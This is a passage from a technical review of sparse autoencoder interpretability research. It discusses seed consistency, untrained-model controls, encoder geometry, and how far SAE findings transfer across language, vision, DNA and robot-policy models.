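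Heap and colleagues suggest that board games gave a different result because useful game concepts are not necessarily rare, so an SAE is less likely to find them in the raw input. The scoring probably also matters. In Othello, a feature of a random network might fire whenever someone plays on the square d3. Automated naming would describe this feature well as "a move to d3", but it would be a poor detector of "black disc on d3", because the disc stays there after the move and can change colour later. Karvonen and colleagues tested only facts like "black disc on d3", which the network has to compute from earlier moves.

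The same consideration may explain why MIND, the method for monitoring robots, found no valid names when Ahmed and colleagues applied it to an untrained copy of OpenVLA. The SAE left 84% of its features unused, and none of the other 2,600 or so kept a name. MIND uses only concepts from a fixed list and tests each name on new episodes, whereas automated naming allows any description that fits, such as "bright patches in the corner of the image". Features that merely pass on the input would therefore often score well under automated naming but get no name from MIND.

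A result from the real robot supports this explanation. Ahmed and colleagues trained probes on an untrained copy of π0.5. In its backbone, the probes detected the concepts of the stove task with a median AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.998 after training. The untrained backbone still receives the camera images and the robot's joint positions, so its activations contain a lot of information about the scene. A lenient measure would therefore have found many concepts there. In the untrained action expert, the probes did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.51.

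But a simpler explanation for the failure on the untrained OpenVLA may be that the SAE learned a poor dictionary, since 84% of its features were unused. Any naming rule would then find little. Running automated naming on the same dictionary would help to settle this. High scores would suggest that MIND's strict rule explains the failure, while low scores would suggest that the dictionary does.

### The same SAE from another random start

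An SAE starts from random numbers set by a seed. If SAEs uncover units that exist in the network, SAEs trained with different seeds should learn the same features. An early study, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), reports that ordinary SAEs with different seeds learned similar features, but SAEs trained only to preserve the model's final output did not.

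In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found much less agreement. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on activations from one layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random seed. Because the features have no natural order, they used the Hungarian algorithm to pair each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other so as to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

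Only 42% of the features met this standard. For a dictionary of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Across nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight. Agreement was lower for larger dictionaries and for those with more active features per token. It increased with longer training and was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs.

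A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. In the two-dimensional example, "tomato" at (0.6, 0.8) and "round" at (0, 1) have a similarity of 0.8, so they would count as the same feature if their encoder directions were also that close. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so 0.7 is far above chance, but it doesn't guarantee that two features should have the same name.

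Features without a match can also have good descriptions. One of them responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The closest partner that the matching found in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. The description may be accurate, but the mismatch weakens the claim that the network itself has a unit for such abbreviations. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but does not give a complete list of the features that the model uses.

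### Different directions in the same space

Groups of features from two SAEs can span the same part of the activation space even when no individual features match. Suppose one SAE has the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has (⅔, −⅓, ⅔), (⅔, ⅔, −⅓) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). The highest similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 0.67, so none would count as shared, even though both sets span the whole three-dimensional space.

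Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature in one SAE reappeared in the other 95. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it did so in at most 5%.

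The unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to allow for their lower frequency, still did much less harm to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. The automatic descriptions of unstable features were also more often about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable features.

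Individual unstable features depended on the seed, but together they covered much the same part of the space in every run. By the researchers' measure, the effective size of this part is 59% to 65% of all the dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable features, so we learn little about what a feature represents from knowing that it lies there.

Gerasimov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data built from features they had chosen, so the right answers were known. When the true features lay in a space with few dimensions, the SAEs found the space but not the individual features. So when SAEs disagree, the network may still have features of its own that the training method can't identify.

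### More data and other remedies

More training data might make the features more consistent. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with reference SAEs trained on 500 million, using the same matching standard as Paulo and Belrose. The share of features that matched the reference rose from 2% to 17% to 29% for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, and from 28% to 41% to 47% for one with an L1 penalty. The reconstructions were already close to the reference's at the smaller sizes, so an SAE can reconstruct well without learning the same features as the reference.

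Agreement is much higher without the similarity requirement, but the paired features can have little in common. Even at 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder pairings gave the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK features. In one pair from the L1 SAEs, the feature from the small run responded to medical topics, while its partner in the reference responded to mathematical expressions and code.

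Some of the improvement may come from longer training instead of more varied data. Ghosh and colleagues say they kept the number of training steps fixed, but they also say they used each activation only once, in batches of 2,048, which would allow about 2,400 steps with 5 million tokens and 244,000 with 500 million. The runs may also have started from the same random numbers, since two of the three example pairs have the same index in both SAEs. With independent starts, the agreement could be lower.

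Other remedies change how the dictionary is built. Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from several SAEs, kept those that reappeared most often and used them to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. Fel and colleagues proposed Archetypal SAE for vision models in 2025. Gerasimov and colleagues describe it as anchoring the dictionary's directions to "archetypes" derived from the data. If these archetypes stay the same from run to run, random initialization has less influence on the result.

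A dictionary can be consistent across seeds and still be wrong, because repeated training can reveal errors caused by the random start but not errors that the training method produces every time. The "tomato" feature would tend to reappear with every seed because the sparsity penalty favours it, and so would absorption.

### Why the percentages don't compare

Agreement between SAEs trained from different random starts depends heavily on the size of the dictionary and on which features are counted. This makes it hard to compare MIND's results with those for language models, though MIND's seem much better. Two of its SAEs for OpenVLA shared 81% to 83% of their named features. On the real robot, an SAE trained from a second random start recovered 86% to 100% of the features whose names still fit on new attempts. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that matches fell from 92%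 for a dictionary of 512 features to 55% for one of 32,768, although the largest dictionary also had twice as many active features. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports 93% for an SAE with only 15 features.

| Source | Features in the dictionary | Features compared | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | 15 | All | 93% |
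| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 4,096 | All | 87% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | 16,384 | All, decoder only | 75% |
| Ahmed and colleagues, OpenVLA | 16,384 | Named features only | 81–83% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | 32,768 | All, encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 | All, encoder and decoder | 30% |

Counting only named features probably raises MIND's figure considerably. MIND doesn't name features that rarely fire, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that features which fire often are more likely to reappear. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features, of which 2,000 have names. If 82% of the named features and 30% of the others reappear, only 36% of all the features do.

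The standards for a match also differ. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and allowed several features to have the same partner, while Paulo and Belrose required agreement in the encoder as well. Ahmed and colleagues don't say how similar two features had to be to count as a match. The studies also used different models, layers, types of SAE and amounts of data. A fair comparison would apply one matching rule to all the studies and report the results for named and unnamed features separately.

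### Which studies used these controls

MIND, by Ahmed and colleagues, comes closest to using all three controls, with exact labels from a simulator, an untrained copy of the policy and SAEs trained from two random starts. Swann and colleagues made a related comparison by training an SAE on an image encoder that had been trained on images but not on robot data.

In vision, Gorton's drawn curves and the 3D scenes that Fel and colleagues rendered provide tests with known answers, because the researchers knew the exact angle or lighting. Klotz and colleagues used an untrained SAE on trained vision models, which tests whether training the SAE matters but not whether its features depend on what the vision model learned. Thasarathan and colleagues compared their universal SAE with separately trained ones, but the two kinds had different training goals, so differences between them may not come only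 from their random starting weights.

For DNA, Brixi and colleagues came closest to a test with known answers when they inserted frameshifts at chosen places in human genes. The main results on Evo 2, Borzoi and HyenaDNA otherwise depend on annotations, known motifs and altered sequences. Ali's scrambled labels and randomly selected features help rule out chance matches, but they don't test whether an untrained DNA model would yield the same features. An untrained model would be a particularly useful control for features that may just copy the input, such as the HyenaDNA feature that activates on C.

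## How far evidence from one domain supports claims in another

When a test hasn't been run in one domain, we can't assume it would give the same result as in another. SAEs gave poor results on untrained board-game models but good ones on untrained text models, and we can't infer from either result what would happen with an untrained DNA model. The table compares the four domains.

| | Language | Vision | DNA | Robots |
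|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of input | Token | Image patch or position | Base | Token, or average over a timestep |
| Source of names | Text on which the feature fires | Images on which it fires, human labels | Genome annotations, motif databases | Videos, simulator labels |
| Independent ground truth | Exact for board games, scarce for ordinary text | Exact for drawn and rendered images, human labels for photographs | Exact for inserted mutations, otherwise partly predicted by software | Exact in simulation |
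| What can be steered | The text the model writes | Labels, segmentation, matching words | The predicted bases, though tests of names are lacking | The robot's movements |
| Strongest positive result | Raising an addition feature made Claude 3 Sonnet add instead of multiply | Removing 495 features raised CLIP's accuracy on one set of images with misleading text from 54% to 79% | f/19746 found prophages in 80 genomes almost as well as a trained classifier | Steering OpenVLA worked for 12 of 14 motion concepts |
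| Strongest negative result | SAE features did not beat ordinary classifiers in 113 tasks | One score averaged about the same for trained and untrained SAEs | Simple motif matching gave hundreds of spurious features | Steering a precise feature in π0.5 moved the arm the wrong way |

The positive results support a different claim in each domain. Those for language, vision and robots come from changing features and observing the output. The DNA result comes from detection alone, so it doesn't show that Evo 2 uses the feature. The vision result concerns hundreds of features together, while the language result concerns one.

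### Four claims in one

The argument "it worked there, so it works here" combines four claims about the new model:

- The training method runs, so an SAE can rebuild the activations from a few features.
- The activations really are sparse sums of directions.
- The names of the features are correct.
- The model uses the features to compute its output.

Results from other domains are good evidence that the training method will run, because the loss contains nothing specific to words or images and needs only a large set of activations. The best settings carry over less well. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) found that sparsity and wide dictionaries did most to make individual CLIP features respond to one thing, but Swann and colleagues kept their dictionary for π0.5 small to limit dead features. Settings can also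 differ between robot policies. Grant and colleagues found that π0.5 and a variant of OpenVLA needed an SAE that processes each token separately. Two other policies still worked with averaging across tokens, but only when the researchers added the SAE's output to the original activations as a correction.

Whether activations are sparse sums of directions depends on the data and the network. In the toy experiments by Elhage and colleagues, superposition appeared only when features were usually absent. Concepts in text are often this rare. For example, few sentences mention the Golden Gate Bridge. But genes cover most of a bacterial genome, and a robot's gripper always has a position. Success with text is therefore better evidence that sparse autoencoders can find rare features in other domains, such as frameshifts in DNA, than that they can find common or continuous ones.

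*Features Emerge as Discrete States* reports that SAE features in a model that reconstructs 3D objects behaved more like switches between discrete states than like smoothly varying quantities. An SAE can reconstruct such activations too, so a low reconstruction error wouldn't reveal the difference.

Evidence that a feature is named correctly hardly carries over to other domains, because a name links one feature in one dictionary to one concept. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in a language model gives no support to the name "prophage" for f/19746 in a DNA model. Knowledge of how naming goes wrong does carry over. For instance, absorption could also occur in DNA models. If a common family of phages has its own feature, a general prophage feature may stay off on that family, just as a "starts with S" feature can stay off on "snake". Such warnings carry over better than successes because the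 autoencoder's training loss alone can cause the error, while a success also depends on what the network learned.

Whether a model uses a feature depends on the model's later layers, so results from other models provide very little evidence of it. Steering with MIND's features usually moved the robot arm as the feature's name described in OpenVLA, but not in π0.5. If a steering result doesn't carry over between two policies that both move robot arms, there is little reason to expect one to carry over from Claude, a language model, to Evo 2, a DNA model.

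Success in one domain is therefore a good reason to train an SAE on a model from another, but it is weak evidence that the labels given to the new features are correct. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, applies the ReLU autoencoder used on language models to vision models, but requires explanations that people can understand, that controlled experiments can test and that allow precise interventions in the vision model itself.

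### Each SAE design assumes a geometry

Using a method in a new domain also means accepting its assumptions. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show that the design of an SAE's encoder limits which concepts its features can pick out. They treat the encoder's last step, such as ReLU or TopK, as replacing a list of numbers with the nearest list the design allows.

With ReLU, a feature fires on activation x when

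w · x + b > 0

A ReLU feature fires on an activation x when w·x + b > 0, where w is the feature's row in the encoder and b is an offset. The feature therefore fires on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activations, and so does a JumpReLU feature. Either kind can match a concept perfectly only if a flat boundary separates the concept from everything else.

Suppose a vision model represents brightness along one direction, with dim images at 1, medium ones at 2 and bright ones at 3. One ReLU feature can pick out the bright images by firing on everything above 2.5, and another can pick out the dim ones by firing on everything below 1.5. No single cut-off picks out only the medium ones. A feature that fires above 1.5 finds all of them, but it also fires on all the bright images. If the three kinds of image are equally common, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.67.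 Medium images can still be identified by checking that this feature is on and the one for bright images is off, but it would be inaccurate to label either feature "medium".

Hindupur and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on clusters of points in a plane, where each cluster stood for a concept. A straight line could separate a cluster from the others if it was far from the origin, but not if it was close. ReLU and JumpReLU features reached an F1 of 1 on a separable cluster, but never more than 0.5 on an inseparable one. A feature scores 0.5 if it fires on all of one cluster and all of two others of the same size. TopK did somewhat poorly on both clusters, although its best feature captured the separable one quite well.

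A second experiment showed a different weakness of TopK. The researchers created five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 independent directions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of directions, so an SAE with k = 32 would reach that level on only the three simplest clusters. ReLU and JumpReLU could use more features for the more complex clusters and stayed within the error limit for nearly all of them.

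The researchers also designed an SAE called SpaDE to avoid both problems. Each of its features has a point in the space of activations, and the encoder measures how far an input's activation is from every point. It switches on the features with the nearest points and gives them values that add up to 1. SpaDE can use different numbers of features for different inputs, and its features can fire inside a small region instead of everywhere on one side of a boundary. Its best features reached an F1 score of 1 on both clusters in the plane.

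Hindupur and colleagues found similar differences in small language models they trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, using the parts of speech as concepts. TopK needed different values of k to reconstruct different parts of speech well. SpaDE's best features had F1 scores of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower, and their scores peaked at a different sparsity for each part of speech.

The DINOv2 experiment used photographs from ten classes and SAEs with 200 features. SpaDE had the best features for every class, and some, such as those for the tench (a fish) and the French horn, matched their class perfectly. The scores for ReLU and JumpReLU varied from class to class. A researcher who used only ReLU might have concluded that DINOv2 represents some classes much more clearly than others, even though part of the difference came from the SAE.

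These tests favour SpaDE in one respect, because the concepts are mutually exclusive. A word can't be both a noun and a verb in the same place, so grouping activations around points works well. But a sentence can be in French and about a bridge, and many language model features describe such combinations. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge this limit and don't claim that SpaDE is the best design for every model. SpaDE assumes that distance separates concepts, and it can divide them too finely.

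A success with an SAE is evidence about that particular combination of SAE design and model. Guan and colleagues used an L1 penalty on HyenaDNA, the Borzoi study used TopK, and Goodfire used BatchTopK on Evo 2. If one dictionary lacks a motif that another has, the cause may be the SAE design rather than the DNA model. BatchTopK should reduce the problem caused by a fixed k, but Hindupur and colleagues didn't test it. Training several designs on the same layer would help separate the two causes.

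### When two models share weights

A robot policy usually starts from the weights of a vision-language model, so a feature found in the original model may still exist in the policy. Starting from those weights is a much stronger reason to expect similar features than a general resemblance between robots and text.

In a post that they describe as a work in progress, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues tested whether SAE features learned from text carry over to images. They used LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, in a version built on the language model Gemma-2B. An image encoder turns each picture into 576 tokens, a projection layer converts these into the form that Gemma expects, and Gemma processes them together with the text. They ran existing SAEs, trained on the original Gemma with text only, on LLaVA's activations for small photographs of 100 kinds of object. If the features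 carried over, those with names related to dolphins should fire on pictures of dolphins.

The table shows the feature that appeared most often for each of two classes. The number in brackets is how many of that class's 100 images the feature appeared for.

| Layer | Dolphin | Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooking recipes and server deployment (30) | Possessive pronouns (4) |
| 6 | The book *The Blue Zones* (25) | Weather conditions (24) |
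| 10 | Underwater animals and marine research (88) | Aerial activities (62) |
| 12 | Ocean animals and their habitats (77) | Divine creation and celestial glory (92) |

In the early layers, most of the feature names have nothing to do with the pictures, but by layer 10 many fit. This is good evidence that some features learned from text also respond to related images, as Templeton and colleagues found with hand-picked pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. But the names need revising. A feature named "cloud computing and infrastructure" appeared for 89 of the 100 cloud pictures in layer 12. It may respond to anything connected with the word "cloud", and its name may reflect only the sense that was common in the text used to name it.

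The counts measure recall, not precision. Chen and colleagues removed features that appeared more than 1,000 times across the 10,000 images, so a feature that appeared for 89 cloud pictures and 911 others could remain, with a precision of only 9% for clouds. One feature for "references to the sun" appeared for 57 skyscrapers and 47 clouds. This may be reasonable for outdoor photographs, but it makes the feature a poor detector of either.

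Chen and colleagues also trained a classifier on the SAE features and report that it nearly matched the image encoder, which had an average F1 of 0.85 over the classes. A classifier trained on LLaVA's activations at the end of the image reached only 0.48, but it used a single token, while the SAE classifier combined features from all the image tokens. The features therefore retain much of the information about the images, but this result doesn't show whether the features' names are accurate. The researchers also didn't steer LLaVA to see whether it uses the features.

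Some evidence suggests that SAE features are useful in robots. Khan, Boskov and colleagues, in *Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions*, steered a robot policy's actions with a small number of features from its residual stream. Grant and colleagues describe this as steering the gripper with an SAE trained on text. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* reports a related result without an SAE. The researchers compared the output directions of feed-forward layers with the directions for words in the vocabulary, and found some output directions related to speed and direction of movement. Changing these altered the behaviour of OpenVLA and π0, the predecessor of π0.5, in simulation and on a real arm. Words from the original vocabulary therefore still help describe what happens inside a policy after robot training.

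Shared weights don't guarantee shared features. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues caution that insights from language models "do not trivially transfer" to robot policies, partly because many policies add a separate component that generates movements. Robot training can also add features to the inherited part. F128, which fires when the gripper is above an object, is in layer 5 of π0.5's vision-language backbone, but robot training may have created it. Running the same SAE on the original backbone with the same camera images would help to test this. If F128 still fired when the gripper was above an object, the policy probably inherited it. Most of the memorised features that Swann and colleagues describe depend on particular robot scenes, so they are less likely to come from the original model.

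### Similar feature spaces in different language models

Models that don't share weights may still learn similar features from similar data. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared existing SAEs from pairs of language models. They asked whether features have similar relationships to one another in both models, rather than the same directions, since each model arranges its coordinates differently.

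They first ran the same text through both models and paired each feature with the feature in the other SAE whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. They discarded features for punctuation and spaces, pairs whose top-activating tokens shared no keyword, and cases where several features had the same partner. They then compared the decoder directions of the remaining pairs with two measures that don't change when either set of directions is rotated. The first, SVCCA, finds combinations of coordinates in one set of directions that correlate with combinations in the other, and averages these correlations. The second compares the distances between features in one SAE with the distances between their partners in the other.

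For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings of the same features. The score based on distances between features was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. The two sets of features are clearly related, but the lower score suggests that the distances between features differ considerably from one set to the other. For a later layer of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the SVCCA score was 0.3.

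The researchers also compared smaller groups of features. In one comparison of the two Pythia models, 24 emotion features scored 0.83, while random pairings scored 0.15. In Gemma, the result for countries was not statistically significant.

These scores cover only the pairs that remained after filtering, about 10% to 30% in the main comparisons and 7% in the one for Llama. The remaining pairs also had to share a keyword, so the features in each pair already responded to some of the same words. The study therefore supports the claim that language models arrange some shared concepts similarly, but not that most features have a counterpart. Lan and colleagues also say that many features are specific to one SAE.

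The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes work that fitted a simple mapping from the residual stream of a small language model to that of a larger one, and used it to transfer features, probes and steering vectors. Researchers could use such a mapping to find a candidate feature in the larger model, then test whether the feature's name fits there.

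Neither the LLaVA test nor these comparisons can provide much evidence about DNA models. The SAE for Gemma-2B takes 2,048 numbers as input, while layer 26 of Evo 2 produces 4,096. Even if the sizes matched, the coordinates would be unrelated, because the models share no weights. The comparison between language models pairs features by running the same tokens through both models. One could give a language model a string of DNA letters, but its features would mostly reflect how it processes unusual strings. Fitting a mapping between the models would also require matching examples.

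Vision models are an intermediate case because two of them can receive the same photographs even if they share no weights. These shared inputs made the universal SAE possible. A text model and a DNA model share neither weights nor inputs.

### Could unlike networks learn the same structure?

The best reason to expect results to carry over between domains is that very different networks may learn similar representations because they model the same world. Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which predicts that vision and language models become more alike as they improve, even if neither is trained on the other's data. If this held for all kinds of data, a success with text models would be stronger evidence about other models than their lack of shared weights suggests.

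In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity between a vision model and a language model using 1,024 images and their captions. For each image-caption pair, they found the ten images nearest to the image in the vision model and the ten captions nearest to the caption in the language model, then counted how many of the ten images had their own caption among the ten captions. If seven of the ten match, the score is 0.7. Random neighbours would give about 0.01.

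On images and captions from Wikipedia, the highest score between a vision model and a language model was 0.143, or about 1.4 shared neighbours out of ten. With more informative captions, some pairs scored above 0.3. This is far above chance, so the models share some structure. But two vision models scored up to 0.538 on the Wikipedia images, and two language models scored about 0.5 on the captions. Evidence from one vision model should therefore support claims about another vision model more strongly than claims about a language model.

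Researchers disagree about whether the gap will close. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that, among newer language models, stronger ones no longer align better with vision. In one of its examples, the vision model's nearest match for a picture of a car is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same model of car in any pose. Herbst and colleagues found that stronger language models still align better when the captions are clear and detailed. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) that no linear mapping can fully align existing vision and language representations. They attribute this to the data and expect it to persist in larger models.

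*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives a theorem about models that learn by predicting the representation of one view of something from another view of it. Two such models learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if their data show the same world and their pairs of views relate the same states of that world. Images and captions only partly meet this condition. Ordinary text and genomes hardly meet it at all, because most sentences don't describe a stretch of DNA. Evo 2 is also trained on a different task, predicting the next base.

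The evidence from scientific models is more encouraging. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some read a molecule as a string of characters and others as the positions of its atoms, yet their representations were more similar than those of the vision and language models in the original study. Protein models that read sequences agreed even more closely with those that read structures. Models that better predicted the energy of materials also agreed more with the best model.

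Even ordinary language models aligned well with chemistry models when given molecules as strings. This is the closest link to text, but the string-based chemistry models received the same strings, so part of the agreement may come from the shared input. Comparing untrained versions of the models would show how much.

Models' representations can also be similar because they are missing the same details. Nearly all the models produced similar representations of structures very different from their training data, but these representations contained little information. A high similarity score is therefore not enough to show that two models have learned the same concepts. These scores also compare whole activations, not SAE features.

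DNA may be a harder case. In *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics*, Rochkoulets, Vrček and Šikić (2026) trained 15 small models with the same architecture. Five were trained on Wikipedia text and two groups of five on plant genomes, with DNA divided into tokens differently for each group. Within each group, only the random starting weights differed. The researchers then compared each token's ten nearest neighbours in pairs of models. The average overlap was 0.54 for text and about 0.4 for DNA. They attribute the difference to the unpredictability of DNA, which makes models less likely to converge on the same arrangement.

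This result covers only the vectors that the models assign to tokens before any further processing. It may not apply to Evo 2, which is much larger and reads single bases. But the result is a reason not to assume that agreement between language models also exists between DNA models, let alone between a DNA model and a language model.

To test directly whether Evo 2 and a language model group genes in similar ways, one could take genes that biologists have described in words and compare each gene's nearest neighbours in Evo 2 with its description's nearest neighbours in the language model. Related genes often have similar sequences and similar descriptions, so the overlap would show similar grouping only if it were higher than for an untrained Evo 2 or a simple comparison of sequences. Even then, it wouldn't support the name given to a particular feature, because SAEs can divide the same activations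 differently when only their random starting weights differ.
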